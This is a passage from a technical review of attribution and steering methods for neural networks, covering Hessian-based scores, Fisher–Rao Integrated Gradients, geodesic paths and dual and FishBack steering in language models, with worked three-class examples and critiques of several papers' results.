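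SmoothHess and the closed-form Hessian capture different sources of curvature. In the three-class example, SmoothHess would be zero for every logit, while the closed-form Hessian captures the curvature of the softmax but would miss any kinks in the logits. SmoothHess can also be computed for a probability, in which case it includes both the softmax and the kinks. Its main drawback is the size of the full matrix, which has more than 10¹⁰ entries for an ImageNet photograph.

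### Second derivatives in recent methods

More recent methods often use the Hessian for only part of the explanation. Mehrotra and colleagues use second derivatives of a logit, with smoothed ReLUs, to find pixels that interact, and then group them into sets. They score the sets with gradients along a path because second derivatives, like first ones, can vanish where the network saturates. Their method had the highest faithfulness in all eight combinations, but the Hessian alone does not explain this advantage, because the method also relies on a separate model to divide the image into regions. Without those regions, its score on ImageNet with ResNet-101 fell from 0.26 to 0.18, below the 0.23 of Integrated Gradients.

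*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) instead reports four numbers for each feature, averaged over many inputs: the size of its gradient, how much the gradient varies, the feature's own curvature and its interactions with other features. On simulated loan data, the interaction scores identified the one pair of features that the researchers had designed to interact. For classifiers, the method analyzes the largest logit, so it leaves out the curvature of the softmax.

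For language models, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian of the next token's log-probability, which includes the softmax. It estimates the Hessian from random directions, and can replace it with an approximation that drops the logits' curvature, as the closed-form formula does. It adds the resulting score for each input token to the change in the predictive distribution when that token is hidden, then weights the sum by how much information attention carries from that token to the prediction.

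Removing any of the three components lowered the method's scores, so its lead over other methods is not due to curvature alone. One of the main results is also hard to interpret. Its metric is calculated by scaling the total attribution to 1, then subtracting the attribution given to irrelevant text from that given to relevant text. The difference cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10.

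Pramanik and colleagues argue that second derivatives remain informative when the gradient vanishes. This can be true at a flat point of a curved function, but not when the softmax saturates. Both parts of the closed-form Hessian shrink in proportion to 1 − p_t, as the gradient of the log-probability does. The second derivative is also nearly zero in the paper's own example, a softplus unit with a large negative input.

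## Attribution along a path of predictions

The Hessian describes the softmax's curvature around one input, but completeness concerns the whole change from a reference to that input. Integrated Gradients covers this change by following a straight line from a reference image, which the user must choose. Martino and Tschiatschek proposed Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients (FRInGe) in May 2026 to avoid both the hand-picked image and the straight line. FRInGe's reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, known as the uniform distribution. The method defines a path from the network's prediction to the uniform one, then searches for a series of images whose predictions follow that path.

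### Distances between predictions

A path between predictions needs a measure of distance. A common way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k · log(p_k / q_k),

which is zero only when p and q are the same. In the three-class example, the prediction at (1, 1) is p = (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). Its divergence from the uniform distribution u is 0.385, but the divergence of u from p is 0.584. Because of this asymmetry, nLab's *information geometry* page calls KL divergence "not quite a metric".

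For very small changes the asymmetry disappears, and twice the KL divergence equals

ds² = Σ (dp_k)² / p_k.

This is the squared length of a small step under the Fisher–Rao metric. *Information Geometry*, an interactive introduction to the subject, explains that two distributions are far apart in this metric if they are easy to tell apart from a sample. Dividing by p_k accounts for this, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles how often a rare class appears, whereas a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is hard to notice.

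The square-root map described in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) turns this into ordinary geometry. If r_k = 2√p_k, then dr_k = dp_k / √p_k, so ds² is the sum of the (dr_k)², the usual squared length. The r_k² sum to 4, so every predictive distribution lies on a sphere of radius 2. Shortest paths, or geodesics, are therefore arcs of great circles, and the distance between two distributions is

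d(p, q) = 2 · arccos(Σ √(p_k q_k)).

For p and u it is 0.959. The largest possible distance from the uniform distribution is 1.91 with three classes and 3.08 with 1,000.

We find the point halfway along the arc by taking the square roots of both distributions, adding them, rescaling the sum to length 1 and squaring each entry. The table compares this point with those reached by two simpler ways of going halfway from p to u. The last column gives the only input that produces each prediction. It is unique because the logits 2x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 0 give x₂ = log(p₁/p₂) and x₁ = ½ log(p₂/p₃).

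| Halfway point | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the probabilities | 0.519 | 0.296 | 0.184 | (0.24, 0.56) |
| Fisher–Rao geodesic | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.155 | (0.35, 0.53) |
| Halving the logits | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | (0.50, 0.50) |

All three are halfway in some sense, since averaging probabilities and halving logits also follow straight lines, each in its own coordinates. When the logits are linear, Integrated Gradients follows the path in the last row. The geodesic lowers x₁ sooner because x₁ suppresses class 3, and the Fisher–Rao metric gives extra weight to changes in a rare class.

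### From predictions back to inputs

To follow the geodesic, FRInGe must know how a change to the input moves the prediction. Let J be the Jacobian, with one row per logit and one column per input feature. The pullback metric

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

gives the squared Fisher–Rao length vᵀGv of the change in prediction caused by a small step v in the input.

Singla and colleagues derived this matrix as the Hessian of the loss inside a linear region. In a locally linear network, the curvature that the softmax gives the loss in some direction therefore also measures how far a step in that direction moves the prediction. When the logits are curved, the Hessian has an extra term that G lacks.

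The metric varies from point to point. Near (0, 0) in the three-class example, a small step of length ε moves the prediction by 0.94ε along x₁ and 0.47ε along x₂. Near (1, 1), the same step moves it by 0.37ε along x₁ and 0.46ε along x₂, so x₂ has the larger effect there.

G also changes the direction of the path. From (1, 1), ordinary gradient descent toward a uniform prediction lowers x₁ and x₂ by nearly equal amounts. The natural gradient, which is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of G, gives a step in the direction of the geodesic, lowering x₁ 2.2 times as much as x₂.

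### The algorithm

FRInGe starts at the image x and works toward the reference:

1. It computes the prediction p and places equally spaced waypoints on the geodesic from p to u. If τ is the KL divergence allowed per step, one step covers a distance of about √(2τ), so the number of waypoints is d(p, u) / √(2τ), rounded up. With the published settings and a very confident prediction, this comes to about 125 waypoints for ResNet-18 and 42 for ResNet-50.
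2. At the current image, it computes the gradient g of a loss that measures how far the prediction is from the next waypoint.
3. It finds a direction v by solving (G + λI + γ₁LᵀL)v = g + γ₂LᵀLx. The damping term λI makes the equation solvable, since G is zero in most directions. The operator L measures roughness, meaning how sharply each pixel differs from its neighbors. The γ₁ term keeps the step smooth, and the γ₂ term removes roughness from the image itself.
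4. It moves the image by −ηv, where η is the largest step size that respects three limits: the KL budget τ, a maximum distance δ in pixel space and an absolute maximum for η.
5. It multiplies the change in each pixel by the average gradient of the target logit at the two ends of the step, and adds the result to a running total.

After the last step, the program reverses the signs, because the path ran from the image to the reference. G is too large to store for a typical image, so it solves the equation by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of G with a vector. The main tests used up to 25 iterations per step. In the first version of the paper, FRInGe took 4.7 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients.

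The pixel limit δ is there because G is tiny when the network is confident, so moving the prediction by a fixed amount can take a huge change to the image. Without the limit, the early steps in one of the paper's examples had a length of about 50, which is too long for the gradients at the two ends of a step to represent what happens in between.

However, limiting the steps can leave the path's final prediction far from the uniform distribution it is meant to reach. In the first version's diagnostics on VGG-19, the limit cut the average completeness error from 26% to 1.4%, but the final prediction's KL divergence from the uniform distribution rose from 0.19 to 4.7. The maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.9, and an even choice among about nine classes would give 4.7. On ResNet-50, the average completeness error was 42% even with the limit.

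FRInGe's attributions sum to the target logit at x minus the target logit at the image where the path ends. That image differs from one input to the next, and its prediction may be far from uniform. Even if the path reached the uniform distribution, many different images could be its endpoint, because an image has 150,528 pixel values and a prediction has only 999 independent probabilities. Users no longer choose the reference image directly, but they do choose the smoothing and step limits, which help determine the image FRInGe reaches.

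### Grouping the other classes

The November 2026 revision of the paper adds a faster version, FRInGe-B, which treats a prediction as two numbers, the target's probability p_t and the total probability of all other classes. Its reference is 1/C for the target and 1 − 1/C for the other classes combined.

The metric then becomes much simpler. The discussion of the softmax Hessian split the same matrix into two parts, and FRInGe-B keeps only p_t(1 − p_t)·wwᵀ, where w is the gradient of the target's log-odds. It drops the part with R, which describes how the other classes differ from one another. Without smoothing, every step runs along w, and there is no system of equations to solve.

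Dropping R can change the explanation considerably. In the three-class example, very small unsmoothed steps along w lead from (1, 1) to about (0.52, −0.39), where the prediction is (0.333, 0.491, 0.175). Class 1 has reached one third, but class 2 is now the most probable. The attributions for the logit of class 1 are (0.97, 1.39), which rank the second feature higher. The full method would end at (0, 0) and give (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher.

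In a test on 64 images with the network Inception-v3, FRInGe-B took a median of 0.59 seconds per image, compared with 6.5 for FRInGe and 0.81 for Integrated Gradients with 100 steps. But its attributions missed the total they should sum to by 48% on average, compared with 5.5% for FRInGe. In the larger comparison, FRInGe-B ranked pixels better on five of the six networks. The cause is uncertain because each version had its own settings, but there is no sign that modeling the relations among the other classes is worth the extra computation for ranking pixels.

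### A path bent by one score

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, had already replaced the straight line with a geodesic. Their Geodesic Integrated Gradients keeps a fixed reference input, such as a black image, and defines distance through the Jacobian of the one score being explained. For a score f, the metric is

G = ∇f ∇fᵀ.

The path is chosen to avoid regions where the score changes steeply, because the credit assigned along a straight line through such a region can depend on the angle at which the line happens to cross it.

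They also propose an axiom stronger than completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in the score. This rules out large positive and negative attributions that cancel. According to their theorem, a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic of this metric.

The theorem fails as stated, even for a linear function. Let f = x₁ − x₂, with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The score rises by 1, but every path gives the attributions (2, −1), whose absolute values sum to 3, so no path satisfies the axiom. Shortest paths still exist. The length of a path under this metric is the total amount f rises and falls along it, so any path on which f never reverses, including the straight line, has the minimum length. The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, but a path that does so will usually miss the input.

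The software uses a different measure. For small problems, it links nearby points into a graph, weights each link by its length times the average size of the gradient, and finds the path with the lowest total weight. For images, it starts from the straight line and uses an optimizer to push the path away from steep regions without letting it stray too far.

The results are encouraging but limited. On 100 Pascal VOC photographs, hiding the pixels with the largest attributions lowered the predicted class's probability by a score of 0.27. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both scored 0.21, and a random ranking scored 0.16. Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals. Each image took about 14 minutes, or 840 times as long as with Integrated Gradients.

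Geodesic Integrated Gradients explains a class's log-probability, so terms shared by all the logits cannot affect the result, but its path depends only on that log-probability. FRInGe's path takes account of every class, but the method explains a single logit, which shared terms can change. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead takes its geodesics from a generative model of the data to keep the intermediate images realistic.

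### Six networks and ten rivals

Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six standard networks, always explaining the network's top-ranked class. The first version of the paper compared FRInGe with seven other methods. The revision added three more, including BlurIG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. BlurIG integrates gradients along a path of increasingly blurred copies of the image instead of copies that fade to black.

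Two of the measures depend only on the ranking of the pixels. The insertion test starts with a blurred image, restores the pixels with the largest attributions first and records how quickly the target's probability recovers. The deletion test starts with the original image and blurs the same pixels first, so a low score is better.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also uses the size of the attributions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies it to models that combine images and text, and describes it as rewarding attributions in proportion to the observed change in the model's response. Suppose the pixels restored so far hold 50% of the total attribution but have recovered 80% of the probability. The insertion version subtracts the gap of 0.3 from 0.8 to score that point 0.5, then averages the scores over the whole curve. MAS takes absolute values, so it does not check signs.

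| Network | MAS insertion: FRInGe | BlurIG | Integrated Gradients | Insertion: FRInGe | BlurIG | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.443 | 0.492 | 0.563 | 0.415 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.481 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.577 | 0.641 | 0.694 | 0.570 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.691 | 0.666 | 0.588 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.587 |
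| Inception-v3 | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.647 |
| VGG-19 | 0.588 | 0.596 | 0.479 | 0.503 | 0.567 | 0.450 |

FRInGe clearly improves on Integrated Gradients. It has the best MAS insertion score on five of the six networks, but it leads BlurIG by at most 0.03, and BlurIG has the best score on VGG-19. On the deletion version of MAS, FRInGe is best on three networks, SmoothGrad on two and BlurIG on one. BlurIG has the best ordinary insertion and deletion scores on all six networks.

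These tests may favor BlurIG, because both the tests and BlurIG's path remove information by blurring. Martino and Tschiatschek raise this possibility. The same concern applies to FRInGe, whose smoothing terms also remove fine detail. MAS also uses a blurred image. Repeating the tests with another kind of replacement, such as average colors, would show how much this similarity helps the two leading methods.

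The researchers tuned FRInGe separately for each network, using some of the images they also used in the comparison. They tuned for insertion and deletion scores but not for MAS, where FRInGe did best, so the tuning at least did not directly produce its best results.

Another measure, infidelity, adds slight noise to the image and tests whether the attributions predict the resulting change in the logit. It barely distinguished most of the methods. On ResNet-18, for instance, seven of the eleven scored between 0.057 and 0.063. An attribution that sums to a large change is not designed to predict the effect of tiny ones, and a map of zeros would probably have scored about the same.

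FRInGe did not make heatmaps more stable overall. Adding small random noise to 64 images changed its heatmaps less than those of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but more on the other four networks. On Inception-v3, FRInGe's heatmaps were almost three times as sensitive to the noise.

### Geometry or smoothing?

The paper's appendix compares FRInGe with three reduced versions. The first follows the waypoints with plain gradient steps, without the pullback metric or smoothing. The second adds the metric. The third also smooths the image, but not the step. The table averages each score over the six networks.

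| Method | MAS insertion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Waypoints and metric | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Waypoints, metric and image smoothing | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Full FRInGe | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| BlurIG | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

Without smoothing, adding the metric makes every average slightly worse, and both unsmoothed versions do worse than ordinary Integrated Gradients. The improvement appears only with smoothing. BlurIG, which smooths but doesn't use the geometry of predictions, does about as well or better.

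The pictures of the paths suggest why. Without smoothing, the path moves the prediction toward uniform through tiny speckled changes that leave the image looking almost the same, much like those in an adversarial attack. The gradients collected along this path produce a speckled heatmap. With smoothing, the path blurs the parts of the object that the prediction seems to depend on.

The metric could still help when combined with smoothing. Testing this would require removing only the metric while keeping the waypoints and both kinds of smoothing. Martino and Tschiatschek show a similar comparison for one image, using plain gradient steps with image smoothing, and the heatmap is still noisy. One image is weak evidence, and the revised paper acknowledges that its comparisons do not isolate the effect of the geometry.

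### A curved path to a linear score

FRInGe uses the full predictive distribution to choose its path, but it adds up the gradient of only one logit along that path. In the three-class example, this gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (2, 1). Gradient × input gives the same attributions in a single backward pass.

Adding 5x₁ to every logit changes no probability, so the waypoints, the metric and (without smoothing) the path stay the same, but the attributions become (7, 1). For the same reason, FRInGe does not protect against the altered VGG19 that Lerma and Lucas built. Any step that changed the top-left corner of the image would receive credit from the term they added to the logits.

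Adding up gradients of the log-probability along the same path would easily fix this. In the example, the exact geodesic would then give (0.27, 0.48), and Integrated Gradients on the straight line gives (0.29, 0.46). Switching from the logit to the log-probability on the straight line cuts the share of x₁ from 67% to 38%, and then switching to the geodesic cuts it only a little further, to 36%. In a deep network the gradient varies along the path, so the choice of path can matter much more, but the choice of score is still a separate decision.

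The ten methods compared with FRInGe do not include LRP or DeepLIFT, so the study does not show whether a path through predictions improves on either. DeepLIFT would be a useful comparison because it needs a reference but no path. Running DeepLIFT, or Integrated Gradients on a straight line, from the image where FRInGe ends would show whether FRInGe's advantage comes from its path or just from a better reference image.

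## Straight and curved steps in language models

How much the choice of path matters depends on how unevenly a network's prediction responds along it. Several studies from 2026 measured this inside language models, using steering rather than attribution. Steering changes a hidden activation partway through the computation and lets the remaining layers turn it into a new prediction. The change is usually a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts, such as those that call for "run" and those that call for "runs". If equal steps along such a line always had equal effects on the predictive distribution, one fixed slope per direction would describe the network well.

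### Two kinds of straight line

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study the last step of the computation. The final activation is a list of numbers λ, and each possible output y has a fixed vector γ_y. The logit of y is λ·γ_y, so the softmax gives

p_y = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)),  A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ_y).

The term A is the same for every output. Its gradient is the average output vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

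φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ p_y γ_y.

If every change in λ changes the prediction, then λ and φ each determine the prediction completely, so either can serve as coordinates. A straight line in λ averages logits, while a straight line in φ averages probabilities as closely as the model can, since a model with far more tokens than dimensions cannot produce every mixture. Both lines are geodesics in information geometry, although neither is generally the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao metric. The earlier table of halfway points included both, as halving the logits and averaging the probabilities.

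The two midpoints can favor different outputs. Averaging logits favors outputs that both predictions allow, because a very low probability in either one pulls the average down. In MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, the logit midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more probable than it was at either end. The midpoint in φ kept both the black dog and the white dog probable.

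### What a logit leaves out

The logarithm of p_t is the logit of t minus A. The three-class example has the same form, with the two features as λ and the output vectors (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Between the reference and the input, the logit of class 1 rises by 3 and A rises by 2.25, so log p₁ rises by 0.75. An attribution of the logit correctly divides the rise of 3 between the features but omits the rise in A, so it explains the prediction only partly. The straight line it follows is still a valid path in one of the two coordinate systems.

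In this example, φ is (1.33, 0.33) at the reference and (1.93, 0.71) at the input. These are the same two means that the class corrections subtracted from the logit's contributions.

Park and colleagues use a standard identity that explains the errors of the earlier first-order estimates as well. The KL divergence between two predictions is exactly what a first-order expansion of A misses:

KL(p‖p′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

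The gradient at the input accounted for 0.365 of the 0.750 rise in log p₁. The missing 0.385 is the KL divergence of the input's prediction from the uniform one. The gradient at the reference overshot the rise by 0.584, which is the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The errors would be the same for class 2 or class 3, because all the classes share A. So when the logits are linear, the error in a first-order estimate of a change in log-probability depends only on how far apart the two predictions are.

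### Changing one concept and leaving the rest

A linear probe β is a list of weights used to estimate from an activation λ whether a concept is present, with probability σ(β·λ + b), where b is a constant. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to λ. Park and colleagues object that β is for measuring activations, and that treating it as a displacement assumes Euclidean geometry. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the multiple of β to φ and then finds the λ that produces the new φ.

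The three-class example shows the difference. Let the concept be "class 1 rather than class 2", whose log-odds are x₂, so the probe is (0, 1). Class 3 has nothing to do with the concept. Both methods start at (0, 0) and raise x₂ to 1.

| | Activation | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Ordinary steering | (0, 1) | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
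| Dual steering | (−0.31, 1) | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.333 |

Ordinary steering takes probability from class 3. Dual steering lowers x₁ just enough to prevent this, so probability moves only from class 2 to class 1.

In general, dual steering finds the activation that reaches a chosen probe value with the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction. Park and colleagues proved that it also disturbs unrelated outputs least if the probe measures the concept exactly and the concept shifts the odds equally within every pair of outputs, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt".

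The objection to ordinary steering applies to only some explanations. A gradient is the same kind of object as a probe. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients multiply the gradient by a displacement, which requires no measure of distance. But the first-order explanation of Singla and colleagues changes an image in the direction of the gradient itself, which is the best direction only if ordinary length is the right measure of the change.

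In the main tests, the researchers steered the language model Gemma-3-4B between verb forms and from English to French, using more than 300 word pairs and contexts from web text. They also steered MetaCLIP-2 from one object or color to another. Both methods raised the probability of the target concept to almost 1, but ordinary steering moved more probability to unrelated outputs along the way. For example, ordinary steering from a cat to a dog temporarily made a picture containing both animals the most likely one.

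These results appear as graphs rather than tables. Dual steering's advantage was not uniform, since ordinary steering often preserved the unrelated distribution well when its direction was the difference between average activations. The probes also did not meet the theorem's first condition. At a given probe value, dual steering usually produced a lower concept probability than natural contexts did.

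### Steps earlier in the network

Most steering changes a layer well before the softmax. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, argue that common methods treat this hidden space as flat, as if a step of a given length had the same effect in every direction. They define the effect as the KL divergence the step causes. For small steps, this is about half the squared length of the step under the pullback metric G, calculated here from a hidden layer instead of pixels.

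If q is the gradient of the probe's score at that layer, the smallest step, as measured by G, that produces a given change in the score is proportional to G⁻¹q. Replacing G with the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally, gives a step along q.

In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the researchers computed G exactly for 100 contexts at each of four layers and compared it with the closest multiple of the identity matrix. The median difference was between 97.8% and 99.6% of G's size. They present this as evidence that the space is strongly non-Euclidean.

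This measures how unequal the directions are, not how curved the space is. If G were the same at every activation, stretching the axes would make all directions equal, and straight lines would still be shortest paths. The three-class example has exactly linear logits, yet its G differs from the closest multiple of the identity by 58% at the origin. A high score is also hard to avoid in 768 dimensions. A metric that treated 30 directions alike and ignored the rest would score 98%. The finding therefore doesn't show whether equal steps in the same direction have different effects at different activations, which matters most for a linear explanation.

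The steering results are more informative. Wang and colleagues changed verbs to the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and compared methods at the same concept probability. The table shows the median ratio, across cases, of the other method's KL divergence on unrelated words to FishBack's, so values above 1 favor FishBack. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

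| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Same procedure with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The middle row isolates the effect of the metric, a real but moderate improvement that was no longer significant at the deepest layer tested in each of the larger models. The figure for Qwen3-8B also needs care because it includes only cases where both versions reached the target, and the version without the metric reached between 23% and 36% of its targets on that model.

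Wang and colleagues also tried using the softmax's own matrix at the hidden layers, without the Jacobian of the layers in between. On GPT-2 Small, this disturbed unrelated words 1.35 to 2.72 times as much as FishBack did, and at three of the four layers it was worse than using no metric. So a correction for the softmax must account for the layers between the softmax and the hidden layer or input being described. Attribution methods that differentiate a log-probability back to the input do this automatically.

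To save time on the larger models, the researchers computed the Jacobian in G only once, at the starting activation, and updated the softmax part at each of 30 steps. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step made the results less accurate, apparently because each new estimate added noise. This suggests that for a change as small as a verb's ending, the curvature may come more from the softmax than from changes in the network's slope.

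### A model that reads random numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, chose a task in which the correct prediction is known. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689,432". The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its prediction for the next number is a probability distribution over that range. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matched the distribution that produced the list. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of that distribution's mean and standard deviation its belief.

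They then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In each case, the hidden activations traced a smooth, clearly curved line.

Linear probes could still identify the mean, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate lists with means of 300 and 350 worked only for nearby means and became less accurate farther along the curve. Gradients are likewise reliable only near the point where they are computed.

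Sarfati and colleagues steered a language model's prediction from a mean of 300 to one of 500 by adding half the difference between the average last-layer activations for 300 and 700. The mean moved as intended, but the predicted distribution became much wider. When they instead followed a smooth curve through the average activations for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

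It is tempting to blame the softmax for the extra width, but the algebra points elsewhere. Up to a shared constant, the logits of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s are

z_n = (μ/s²)·n − n²/(2s²).

For a fixed s, these are linear in μ, so averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the logits for a mean of 500, with the standard deviation still 100. Averaging the probabilities would instead give a standard deviation of about 224. If the model's logits were those of true normal distributions, a straight line in logits would therefore be the ideal path. Only a normalization step and a linear map separate the last layer from the logits, so the problem must lie in the normalization or in logits that don't quite match those of a normal distribution. Numbers far from the mean are a likely source of the problem, since their probabilities are tiny at one end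 of the path but matter at the midpoint.

The study also tests additivity directly. Starting from the activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the researchers added one shift for a new mean and another for a new standard deviation. The sum did not match the model's actual activations when both had changed. An additive attribution to the mean and standard deviation would fail in the same way, partly because of the choice of variables. The term μ/s² in the formula combines the two, so their effects interact even in a perfect model. If the variables were μ/s² and 1/s² instead, the logits would be exactly additive.

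An independent reproduction on the same model found the same curved lines, the widening under straight steering and the steadier width along the curve. It also found that the additive prediction worked near its starting point and got worse as both quantities moved away from it. Two details were not reproduced. The original study reported that the probe for an intermediate mean could be accurately constructed from its neighbors, but the reproduction found a much weaker match, even with the published code. A drop in the number of dimensions the probes used at the last layer also disappeared when the probes were trained with a different optimizer. Neither discrepancy affects the steering results, but those results have been reproduced only for one small model and one artificial task.

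### From Monday to Thursday

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested straight steps on ordinary-language questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages and another through the corresponding predictions. In both cases, the days of the week formed a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

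The table gives the correlation between the distance separating two answers in activation space and the distance between them along the curve of predictions.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this contrast comes from the method. Both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so the distance between two answers along either curve tends to grow with the number of answers between them.

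In a steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues moved a language model's activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either straight or along the curve, and averaged the resulting predictions over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On straight paths, equal steps had unequal effects. Probability jumped between answers that are not neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

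Integrated Gradients on such a straight path would collect gradients at activations that the model does not normally produce, the same risk as with mixtures of DNA letters. DeepLIFT and AttnLRP avoid this risk, but they also can't show that the prediction changed in jumps. None of these studies included a direct test, which would compute attributions along both paths between the same two activations and check which set better predicts the effect of changing only some of the components.
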